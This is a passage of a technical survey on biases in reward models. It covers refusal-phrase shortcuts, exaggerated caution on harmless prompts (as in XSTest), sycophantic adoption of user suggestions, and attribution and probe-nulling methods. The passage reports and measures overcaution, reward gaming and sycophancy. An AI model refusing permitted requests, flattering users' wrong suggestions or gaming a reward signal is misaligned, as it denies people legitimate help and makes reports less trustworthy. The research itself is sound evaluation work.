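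Let r(d, s) be the score of an answer, where d is 1 if it declines and 0 if it helps, and s is 1 if it contains the stock phrase and 0 if it doesn't. For each prompt,

phrase effect = ½[r(1,1) − r(1,0)] + ½[r(0,1) − r(0,0)]

conduct effect = ½[r(1,1) − r(0,1)] + ½[r(1,0) − r(0,0)].

A positive conduct effect means the reward model gives higher scores to answers that decline. Both effects are averages of margins, so they can be compared across prompts. The table shows these effects, in points, for four imaginary reward models.

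| Reward model | Conduct effect, harmful prompts | Phrase effect, harmful prompts | Conduct effect, harmless prompts | Phrase effect, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges conduct | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Always favours declining | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Always favours the phrase | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Favours the phrase only for harmful prompts | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |

The two models whose scores change with the phrase have a wording shortcut. The model that always scores refusals higher rewards caution too much, but it would do so even if the refusals were worded differently.

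Most tests compare a refusal that has the stock phrase with a helpful answer that doesn't, so they measure only the sum of the effects of declining and of the phrase. On harmful prompts, all four models would score the refusal 2 points higher. On harmless prompts, the models that always favour declining or always favour the phrase would still score the refusal higher, which would distinguish them from the other two. But a model that favours the phrase only on harmful prompts would get the same results as one that judges conduct.

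Even a good reward model might score an answer slightly differently when it includes the phrase "I can't help with that." The phrase can improve an answer that declines, because it makes clear that no help is coming. It should slightly lower the score of instructions for inflating a balloon, because there it is false and confusing. The clearest sign of a shortcut would be a harmful answer scoring higher after a script adds the phrase to the beginning, because the user still gets the harmful information. If that answer then scored higher than one that declines without the phrase, the reward model would be giving more weight to the wording than to whether the answer actually declines.

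### RewardBench's safety subsets

RewardBench has 740 safety pairs in five subsets. Two of them, with 100 pairs each, contain prompts written to elicit dangerous or offensive answers. The chosen answers in these two subsets are all refusals from GPT-3.5, which Lambert and colleagues used because its refusals were more varied and detailed than GPT-4's. The rejected answers come from a chat model without safety training. A reward model could therefore prefer the chosen answers for some feature of GPT-3.5's style rather than because they refuse.

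Two more subsets come from XSTest, a collection of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. In 154 pairs, the prompt is harmful and the refusal should score higher. In the other 250, the prompt is harmless but contains an alarming word, and the helpful answer should score higher. The answers come from several chat models. When none of them had refused a harmless prompt, the researchers used "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." as the rejected answer.

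A reward model that always scores this sentence low will rank those pairs correctly without using the prompt. The harmful subset follows the same rules, so the sentence could be the chosen answer there, and a reward model that always scores it high would get credit. Comparing results on the two subsets exposes both models, because each does badly on one. It doesn't expose a model that recognises harmful prompts and then looks for the sentence.

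Formatting can also help a reward model choose correctly between an answer and a refusal. In one pair, a novelist asks how to describe an assassination. The chosen answer is a list of ten numbered tips, while the refusal is in plain paragraphs. A reward model that scores lists higher would get this pair right because of the formatting rather than the content.

The next table shows, for each XSTest subset, the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the refusal. An ideal model would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second.

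| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 100.0 | 12.8 | 87.2 |
| FsfairX | 97.4 | 10.8 | 86.6 |
| DeBERTa | 76.6 | 16.8 | 59.8 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 46.8 | 8.0 | 38.8 |
| Beaver cost model | 99.4 | 64.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5 | 58.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 87.0 | 83.2 | 3.8 |
| Beaver reward model | 15.6 | 21.2 | −5.6 |

The same developer trained both Beaver models, the cost model to score harm and the reward model to score helpfulness. The cost model preferred nearly every refusal of a harmful request, but also almost two thirds of the refusals of harmless ones. The reward model usually preferred the answer that complied, whether or not the request was harmful. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small chat model whose output probabilities serve as a reward, preferred refusals almost as often for harmless prompts as for harmful ones, so the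 harmfulness of the request seems to have had little influence on its choices. Its preference could be for the stock phrase or for refusals in any wording, and RewardBench can't distinguish the two.

ArmoRM and FsfairX clearly don't prefer refusals for every prompt, but they could still be using the phrase to recognise a refusal once the prompt looks harmful.

The fifth subset gives weak evidence that they do. In its 136 pairs, from the Do Not Answer collection, the chosen answer is harmless but not necessarily a refusal. ArmoRM's accuracy was 79.4 percent on this subset, compared with at least 93 percent on the three subsets where the correct choice is a refusal. FsfairX's accuracy fell from at least 89 percent to 61.8 percent, and DeBERTa's from at least 76 percent to 40.4 percent. Reliance on stock refusals could explain these drops, but they could also occur because the harmful answers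 in this subset are harder to recognise. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat still did well on the subset, at 90.4 percent.

Lambert and colleagues also tested the models on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. ArmoRM agreed with the human choice in 58.8 percent of pairs and FsfairX in 48.4 percent, which is no better than chance. These reward models can distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer almost perfectly, but they are poor at predicting which answer annotators considered less harmful. This is partly because annotators often disagree, but a model that had learned mainly to recognise refusals would produce the same contrast.

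### Five ways to respond to a doubtful request

RewardBench's results are for models from 2024 or earlier. Zheng and colleagues tested five somewhat newer reward models, two of them from Skywork, as well as GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o generated questions that sound harmless, such as a request for classic jokes, and gave each a benign motive and a malicious one. The person asking for jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The researchers kept 45 questions whose motives human annotators found clear, and GPT-4o wrote five answers to each:

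- A direct refusal says only that the assistant can't answer.
- A refusal with an explanation adds the reason.
- A redirection declines but suggests a safer, related topic.
- Partial compliance gives vague, general information and never says that it is declining.
- Full compliance answers the question.

To compare the reward models, the researchers standardised each one's scores. This doesn't remove the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, but the average order of the five answers is still meaningful because every prompt has all five.

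When the prompt included a benign motive, most of the reward models ranked full or partial compliance highest. With a malicious motive, they ranked direct refusals and refusals with an explanation highest. The same stock phrases were thus ranked higher or lower depending on the user's motive, which is evidence against a fixed bonus for refusal wording. The models' rankings differed more on a second set of 440 questions that look harmful but can be harmless in context. Two models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, while the others ranked it lower.

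Partial compliance is the most relevant case for wording, because it is the only one of the four ways of withholding help that contains no refusal statement. Zheng and colleagues report that the reward models often ranked it lowest of the four, even though the 480 people in their user study reacted to it best. Its negative effect on ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction was less than half that of a direct refusal. (The low ranking is hard to reconcile with the models' preference for partial compliance when the motive was benign, so it is probably safest to apply it only to malicious motives.)

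A shortcut that rewards refusal phrases could explain the low scores for partial compliance, but so could the content of those answers. A partly compliant answer is deliberately vague, and it may help someone with a malicious motive more than a refusal would. The participants' ratings don't show that the reward models were wrong either, because people asked to imagine a malicious motive still preferred full compliance, and a developer wouldn't want a reward model to share that preference. A cleaner test would compare the refusal that includes an explanation with a copy that omits only the words that refuse.

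### Safety training without the refusal statement

Kim and Kim made this deletion, but in the training data of chat models. Their results concern fine-tuned policies and not reward models.

The researchers divided each safe answer into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. A language model rewrote 256 safe answers into versions with the statement only, the rationale only, or both. They fine-tuned language models on each version, together with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that two of these models complied with in two harmful and two harmless test sets. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones on the surface.

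| Model and training answers | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statement and rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama, statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Llama, rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Mistral, statement and rationale | 1 | 0 | 49 | 55 |
| Mistral, statement only | 5 | 1 | 56 | 53 |
| Mistral, rationale only | 4 | 6 | 75 | 77 |

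Removing the statement raised compliance with harmless requests by about 20 to 30 percentage points. The Llama model trained on both the statement and the rationale refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained only on rationales gave instructions. Kim and Kim call the two versions' safety comparable, although compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2 to 6 percent for Llama and from 0 to 6 percent for Mistral.

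The content of the rationale also mattered. The Llama model complied with 80 percent of the harmless XSTest requests when the rationale named the requested action, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and with 66 percent when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". A general rationale can be reused almost as easily as a stock phrase, so it may have the same fault to a lesser degree.

These results support the idea that a repeated phrase in safety data can become associated with superficial features of the prompt, but the size of the effect may not carry over to reward models. Once a chat model has opened its answer with "I'm sorry, but", it will most likely go on to refuse. Consistent with this, moving the statement from the beginning of the training answers to the end raised the Llama model's compliance on XSTest from 39 to 60 percent. A reward model processes the complete answer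 before giving a score, so an early phrase can't settle the score before the rest is processed.

The rewritten answers would still be useful for testing reward models. The rationale-only versions decline without a stock phrase, and answers of that kind are the hardest to obtain for the crossed test. A developer could also train two reward models on the same preference pairs, one with the refusal statements and one without them, and compare how much a stock refusal phrase changes each model's scores.

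Some developers already add a separate penalty for refusals. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the score from Skywork-Llama-8B with one from GPT-5-mini, which rates how strongly an answer refuses. This doesn't show that the Skywork model favours refusals, because the method doesn't measure its preference separately. GPT-5-mini may itself judge refusals by their wording, since its instructions define a refusal by phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", although the rating scale also mentions answers that leave out key details. A policy trained on its ratings could learn to drop the apology and still withhold the help.

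## Which words in an answer move its score?

Rewriting an answer can test a cue only after someone has suspected it. Attribution starts from an answer and divides its score among the tokens, so a phrase that nobody had considered can turn up with a large share. However, different ways of dividing the score often disagree, and an attribution is best treated as a suggestion about which phrase to rewrite next. (Later sections cover attribution to a model's layers, components and sparse features.)

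### Occlusion and gradients

A reward model first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Let E be the embeddings e₁, …, e_N of an answer's N tokens, and let R(E) be the answer's score, with the prompt held fixed. Occlusion replaces one token with a null token, which should carry no meaning, and measures how far the score falls:

occlusionᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e∅),

where e∅ is the null token's embedding. If replacing a word lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.4, the word gets 0.6 points of credit. A word whose replacement raises the score gets negative credit.

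An answer with 300 tokens needs 300 extra runs of the reward model, one per token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, avoid this cost with an approximation:

occlusionᵢ ≈ ∇ᵢR(E) · (eᵢ − e∅).

The gradient ∇ᵢR(E) measures how fast the score changes as each number in the token's embedding changes. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all tokens. If the null embedding is all zeros, the formula becomes ∇ᵢR(E) · eᵢ, known as gradient times input.

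The approximation assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the null token and the real one. If the score instead rises by 1 point over the first half of that distance and then levels off, the gradient at the real token is zero. The token's estimated effect is then zero, although replacing it with the null token would lower the score by 1 point.

Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along the whole path. For a baseline E′, such as a row of null tokens,

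IGᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢR(E′ + t(E − E′)) dt.

In the example, the token now gets its full point. The parts add up to R(E) − R(E′), the score minus the baseline score, because the gradient terms summed over all tokens give the rate at which the score changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change. In practice, a researcher approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few dozen points on the path. If the parts then don't add up to the difference in scores, the path needs more points.

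### A Shapley example with three tokens

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the tokens of an answer join one at a time in random order. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it joins:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every subset S of the other tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and v(S) is the score when only the tokens in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the tokens in which exactly those in S come before token i.

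*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example using the answer "I like apples", in which a mask replaces each missing word.

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

Three words can join in six orders. "I" comes first in two of them and adds 0.3 each time. In one order it joins after "like" alone and adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. In another it joins after "apples" alone and adds 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1. In the last two it joins after both and adds 2.1 − 1.7 = 0.4. The average is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.32. (Two of the intermediate steps that Koo and colleagues print use different scores, but their final values match this table.)

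| Word | Score on its own | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| like | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| apples | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.17 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the answer's score of 2.1. Occlusion measures each word's effect when the other two are present. In this example, "I" and "like" add more to the score with other words present than alone, so the occlusion values add up to more than 2.1.

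The number of subsets doubles with each added token, from 8 for three tokens to more than a million for twenty, so nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for an ordinary answer. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of parts by treating whole phrases or sentences as single units. It also sorts the units into groups and calculates Owen values, which use only the orders that keep each group's units together. The number of scores needed then grows with the square of the number of units.

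The example shows that Owen values can differ from Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues say the two are provably equal. If "I" and "like" form a group, only four of the six orders remain, and the values become 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20. The differences are small here, but in a long answer the grouping is one more choice that can affect which words get the credit.

### Attributing the margin

Attributing the margin between two answers' scores explains why the reward model scored one above the other. This is more useful than attributing a single score, which explains why an answer scored higher than its baseline, usually a row of null tokens. Researchers rarely want to know that, since almost any sensible answer would score higher than the baseline.

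It also avoids a problem with the arbitrary constant that each prompt adds to its scores. The constant cancels if the reward model scores the baseline too, but Cao and colleagues set the value of an empty answer to zero. If the prompt's constant in the example were 3 points higher, every score in the table would rise by 3 except the first, which is fixed at zero. Each word comes first in a third of the orders, so each would gain 1 point of credit, although the reward model's preferences would be the same.

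Shapley values can explain a margin, the difference between two answers' scores, with little extra work. A researcher can attribute each answer's score separately and reverse the signs for the second answer. This works because subtracting one score from another also subtracts their Shapley values. The results add up to the margin as long as the blank versions of the two answers have the same score, which they may not if the answers differ in length.

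When two answers have the same number of tokens and differ in only a few, the second can serve as the baseline for integrated gradients. Suppose "I like pears" scores 1.6, which is 0.5 less than "I like apples". The words "I" and "like" have the same embeddings in both answers, so eᵢ − e′ᵢ is zero and their attributions are zero. The whole 0.5 difference is attributed to having "apples" in place of "pears". The single-score attribution gave "apples" 1.17 points, but it might have given "pears" much of that too.

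### Where attributions go wrong

**Masked text is unlike anything in the training data.** Reward models learn from complete answers, not from text with gaps such as "I _ apples". If masking "the" lowers a score, the cause may be the damaged sentence. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reward model can score partial text meaningfully. They fill the gaps with blank spaces, but write that ideally they would have a language model fill them in many different ways and average the scores. Integrated gradients have a similar weakness, because the points along the path are blends of embeddings that match no real token.

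**The baseline affects the result.** Wu and colleagues tried four null tokens as the baseline in their process-to-token method, which turns the scores of a process reward model (one that scores each step of a solution) into rewards for individual tokens. They trained a policy with each version and ran it on seven mathematics tests. Average accuracy was 53.8 percent with the padding token that fills up short texts, 52.5 with the average of all embeddings, 51.4 with a vector of zeros and 50.3 with the token that marks the end of a reply. They suggest the end token did worst because it isn't neutral. Whether a reply is complete affects the reward model's scores, so inserting an end token adds information when it should only remove some.

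The effect of one word on the score can depend on which other words are in the answer. Suppose a reward model subtracts 2 points from any answer with at least one hedge, and an answer contains both "perhaps" and "I think". Removing either one alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both zero credit. Shapley values give each −1, which identifies them as hedges that matter, but a reader might then expect the score to rise by 1 point when one is removed. It rises only when both are removed, and then by 2 points.

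**Some cues don't belong to any single token.** A reward model that adds 0.01 points per token gives a 300-token answer 3 points for length, but no single word would stand out. Occlusion with a null token misses this bonus entirely, because the number of tokens stays the same and the bonus remains in the baseline score, which the attribution doesn't divide among tokens. Tone is also spread over many words. Agreement can't be located in one token either, because it depends on how the answer relates to the prompt.

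**Attribution methods can give much of the credit for a score to the end of the answer.** The reward head uses the hidden state of the last token. Cao and colleagues show a film review in which an older method, based on attention weights (which control how much information a token takes from each of the others), gives much of the credit to the final full stop. Their Shapley values give 4.0 points to "moving", 2.2 to "powerful", and mostly negative credit to "disturbing to sit through", which makes more sense for a model that scores how positive a review is. But Koo and colleagues found that almost all the methods they tried, including Shapley values, gave the last token substantial credit.

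### Better training doesn't make an explanation faithful

All three papers use attribution to train policies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy gets the reward model's score only at the end of an answer, which makes it hard to learn which tokens helped. Spreading the score over the tokens can speed up learning, and the papers report good results. For example, policies trained with Cao and colleagues' method scored higher on all three of their tasks than policies given the whole score at the end. But these results don't show that the credited words moved the score.

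A policy can reach a high score even if the attribution is wrong. One reason is that redistributing the score doesn't change which policy is best, as Koo et al. and Cao et al. both prove for their methods. Roughly, if the parts add up to the original score, every complete answer still earns the same total. This would be equally true if the score were divided at random.

Experiments by Cao and colleagues also suggest that an uninformative attribution can do about as well as no attribution. In one control, they divided the score evenly among all tokens, which gives no information about which words mattered. On film reviews, this reached an average score of 7.73, against 6.86 when the whole score was given at the end, and on summaries it reached 1.68 against 1.60. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller, and on the third task the even split did worse.

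In an even clearer case, Wu and colleagues trained a better policy with a worse explanation. Their best version uses only the size of each token's effect on the score, so it doesn't distinguish words that raised the score from words that lowered it. Keeping the sign of the effect reduced accuracy from 53.8 to 52.6 percent. They suggest that the positive and negative parts within a step may be out of balance.

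### Checking a credited phrase

Researchers can check an attribution directly by changing the credited phrase, keeping the text fluent, and scoring the answer again. Suppose an attribution gives −1.5 points to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A researcher could replace this with "The answer is" and leave the rest unchanged. If the score rises by about 1.5 points, the attribution correctly predicted the change. If it rises by only 0.1, most of the assigned effect probably came from the masking or the baseline.

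The edit must be fluent for this to be a separate test, because masking the phrase again would repeat the original error and seem to confirm it. Deleting the phrase is enough if the rest of the sentence still reads naturally. Otherwise, replacing it by hand with a short phrase is better than asking a language model to rewrite the whole answer, which would bring back the tidying that *RATE* was designed to cancel.

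A single edit proves little, because almost any change moves the score slightly. The researcher should also change a phrase of similar length that got almost no credit, and repeat both edits on many answers. If the attribution is useful, the predicted and measured changes should be correlated, and changing the credited phrases should have a larger effect than changing the others. When a prediction fails, the answer may contain a second phrase with the same effect, like the two hedges above, so the researcher should look for one and try removing both.

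Passing this check shows that the reward model relies on the phrase in those answers, though not that the phrase is a shortcut.

### Scoring every one-token answer

One-token answers avoid the problems of masking and interactions because the whole score comes from that token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies include words in many languages, word fragments, emojis and pieces of code.

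The ten reward models tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nearly all were in the top twenty on RewardBench. Some were built on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and the others on versions of Meta's Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000.

The rankings were positively correlated but often very different. Two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, and also gave high scores to "wonder", "hope" and the obscure word "sonder". The Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top. The lowest-scoring tokens differed more. They were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based one.

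Both models also gave very low scores to some names for groups of people, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words are common in rejected answers, because harmful answers often mention such groups. They also compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking from a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" came about 200th on the website and about 6,600th on average for the models. The website's visitors may not be representative, but a gap this large suggests that the term itself lowers the score.

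### Framing and word frequency

Christian and colleagues repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The scores for "best" and "greatest" were highly correlated. With "worst", negative words scored higher, as they should. The models also distinguished more finely among the words that suited the question. For "greatest", the score rose more steeply with a word's positivity among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. For "worst", the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but only in five of the individual models.

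Many tokens scored low as answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" prompts, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. If the models treated the two prompts as opposites, words that scored low on one would score high on the other. A word that lowers the score regardless of the question behaves like a shortcut. Low scores on both prompts make sense for a piece of code, which answers neither question, but they are more troubling for "Jews", which appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short answers to both.

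More common words also tended to score higher. The link was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this, so the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word is. The link was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers compare this link to people's tendency to like what they have often seen, but common words may also make more natural one-word answers, which the adjustment doesn't cover.

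Christian and colleagues suggest that the reward models inherited the link with frequency from the language models they were built on. A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence that such preferences carry over. The researchers tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts, half positive and half negative. On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The pattern reversed on negative prompts. The underlying Llama and Gemma language models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave these words.

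The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. The gap narrowed after 77,000 preference pairs, but it took roughly 100,000 to mostly remove it. So a word can affect the score for reasons that have little to do with the preference data. The two models that favoured "love" and "freedom" may be an extreme case, because their developer used a training method designed to preserve abilities of the original language model.

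### From one word to a full answer

"Freedom" can score high as a one-word answer about the greatest thing ever without improving an answer about tax returns. In an ordinary answer, the word is one of several hundred tokens, and its effect depends on the words around it. The search also can't detect the effects of length, lists or a hedge at the start of a paragraph. Reward models probably saw very few one-word answers in training, so these scores may be as unreliable as those for masked text.

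Christian and colleagues also tested longer answers on the Gemma-based model that favoured "LOVE". There are too many possible answers of even three tokens to score them all, so they used a search that starts with a string and repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by gradients. Code fragments again scored lowest, and many of the highest-scoring answers were ungrammatical and contained emojis. The search also found that putting bold markers around "LOVE" raised its score from 4.56 to 9.05. The earlier search for single words had missed this effect, which fits the preference for bold text in other reward models.

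Christian and colleagues describe these results on longer answers as preliminary evidence that the findings generalise. The results come from one model and a handful of searches, and the researchers didn't test the effects of framing or frequency on longer answers. The strings are also the most extreme that the search could find, so they may be weak evidence about ordinary text.

A more direct test would put the words into normal answers. A researcher could collect sentences in which either "love" or "freedom" fits, swap one for the other, and compare the change in score with the difference between the two words' scores as one-token answers. The same test could use names for groups of people, in answers where mentioning them is appropriate, to show whether their very low scores carry over to the kind of text reward models are meant to judge.

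## Can style be separated from content inside the model?

Style can be only partly separated from content inside the model. Removing a single direction from the hidden state removes most of the penalty for hedging, and the reward model still ranks ordinary answers about as well as before. Similar edits have mixed results for length. For agreement with the user, they remove more useful agreement than harmful agreement. It is also hard to show that a direction named "hedging" or "length" carries nothing else.

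As a formula, the reward head's weighted sum is

r = w · h + b,

where h is the last token's final hidden state, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Researchers can divide h in two ways. They can separate the part that lies along some direction, such as one for hedging, from the rest. Or they can divide it by layer, because each layer of the network adds its output to the hidden state it receives:

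h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L).

Here h₀ is the last token's embedding. Each layer has an attention block, whose output a brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, whose output m comes from processing each token on its own. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a single-author preprint about a software library of that name, multiplies every term by w. This divides the score itself, so w · m₁₂ is the number of points that the MLP block in layer 12 adds directly. (The network also rescales h just before the reward head, so the division is exact only if that scaling stays fixed.)

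### Probes and nulling

A difference-of-means probe finds a direction for a cue. The researcher collects hidden states for answers with the cue and for answers without it, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1:

p = (average h with the cue − average h without it), divided by its length.

For hedging, Fein and colleagues used pairs of hedged and direct answers like those in their behavioural test. The number p · h then tends to be higher for hedged answers, so researchers can use it to detect hedging.

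A working probe shows that the property can be read from the hidden state, but not that the score uses it. The network was first trained to predict text of every kind, so its hidden state encodes many things the reward head may ignore. If the probe direction p is perpendicular to the reward head's weight vector w (w · p = 0), moving the hidden state h along p leaves the score unchanged, however accurate the probe is.

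To find out whether the score uses the direction, the researcher has to intervene. Nulling removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe:

h_null = h − α(p · h)p.

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component and lowers the score by (p · h)(w · p). Before nulling several directions together, researchers make them perpendicular to one another, since they would otherwise subtract any shared part twice.

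### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, the first for content and the second for style, with w = (2, 1) and b = 0. A stylish answer with h = (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A plain answer with the same content has h = (3, 0) and scores 6.

| Direction nulled | Stylish answer, h | Stylish answer, score | Plain answer, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 7 | 6 |
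| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.44, −1.08) | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Nulling (0, 1) removes only the one point that came from style. The direction (0.6, 0.8) also overlaps with content. A probe would learn this direction if the stylish answers used to build it were also better, by 3 units of content for every 4 units of style. The probe would still detect style, but nulling its direction lowers the stylish answer's score by 5.2 points and turns the bonus for style into a penalty of 0.6. Each unit of content now adds 0.8 points instead of 2.

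A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and no label shows which direction represents content. Researchers therefore judge an edit by whether it reduces the cue's influence and leaves the model as good at everything else.

### Nulling length

Fein and colleagues built a length direction for each of their five reward models from the short and long correct solutions in their mathematics test. For each model, before and after nulling this direction, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the model scored the long correct solution above an incorrect one, and the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2.

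| Reward model | Long correct solution preferred, before | After | Length correlation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7 | 46.6 | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2 | 75.5 | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0 | 81.4 | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5 | 75.9 | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 0.267 | 0.305 |

For DeBERTa, the oldest model, the edit worked as a length correction should, nearly eliminating the correlation between reward and length on answers quite unlike the mathematics solutions used to build the probe. Accuracy on long solutions also fell slightly below chance, which confirms that the model's earlier accuracy on them came entirely from length.

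The four newer models had penalised the long solutions, and nulling reduced that penalty, though the change was not statistically significant for Skywork-Llama-8B. Accuracy on short solutions changed by less than a point in all four. But on RewardBench 2 their scores already rose with length, and the edit slightly strengthened that correlation, with a statistically significant change for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues expected this, since removing a penalty on long answers should raise those answers' scores. Nulling one direction therefore can't bring both measures of length bias to zero. The behavioural tests hinted that the newer models penalise padding rather than length itself. If so, the probe may have found a direction for padding.

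The researchers also tested the edit in best-of-n selection, with 64 candidate solutions to each mathematics question. Averaged over the five models, the size of the correlation between length and score among candidates for the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Average accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. For open-ended prompts, the researchers built new probes from long and short answers to such prompts, because a probe's quality depends on the examples used to build it and a length direction is partly specific to the type of text it came from.

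### Nulling hedging

The results for hedging are the best evidence that a cue can be separated. The accuracy penalty for hedging a correct answer, which had averaged 22.6 percentage points, lay between −3.6 and 1.8 points in all five models after the edit. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1 percent both before and after. (The accuracies listed for the individual models average 69.8 after the edit, with most of the loss in DeBERTa.)

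After nulling, the models still preferred the direct version of a correct answer in 56 to 77 percent of cases when their own ranking was right. When their ranking was wrong, they preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, up from 2 before the edit. So the edit seems to have removed a fixed penalty for the phrase and left a preference that depends on how highly the model scores the answer, which is roughly what a reader would want.

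However, an edit can damage a reward model without much changing its test-set accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores. Fein and colleagues also counted an edit as harmless if they could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. In one of the three Skywork models, nulling the hedging direction cut the average margin between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 points, although accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points in any of the three. Hedging alone is unlikely to account for three quarters of the margin on a varied test set. The direction probably carried much of what that model uses to judge quality, as (0.6, 0.8) does in the example, and the ranking survived because other directions favor the same answers. The lost margin would still matter in reinforcement learning,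 where cutting the reward to a quarter has the same effect as making the KL penalty four times as large.

### Confidence ratings and position

For stated confidence levels, the useful strength of the edit varied by model. The researchers nulled directions for "low", "medium" and "high" and again correlated each model's preferred rating with its correctness. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, full nulling raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, full nulling reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of the component left it unchanged. That model's preferred rating already contained some information about correctness, which full nulling removed along with the bias. At α = 1.5, which overshoots and reverses the component, the correlation was close to zero in every model.

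Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend on the correct option's position in a list of choices. DeBERTa's accuracy on GSM8K varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 27.7 percentage points, which nulling reduced to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation was 7.6 points before nulling and 7.7 after.

### Nulling agreement

The agreement probe compares an answer that repeats the user's suggestion with one that gives a different option. The table shows how nulling the probe's direction changed two rates, averaged here over the four question sets. The first is how often a model that ranked the right answer first without the suggestion switched to a wrong suggestion. The second is how often a model that ranked a wrong answer first without the suggestion switched to a right suggestion.

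| Reward model | Adopts wrong suggestion, before (%) | After | Adopts right suggestion, before (%) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |

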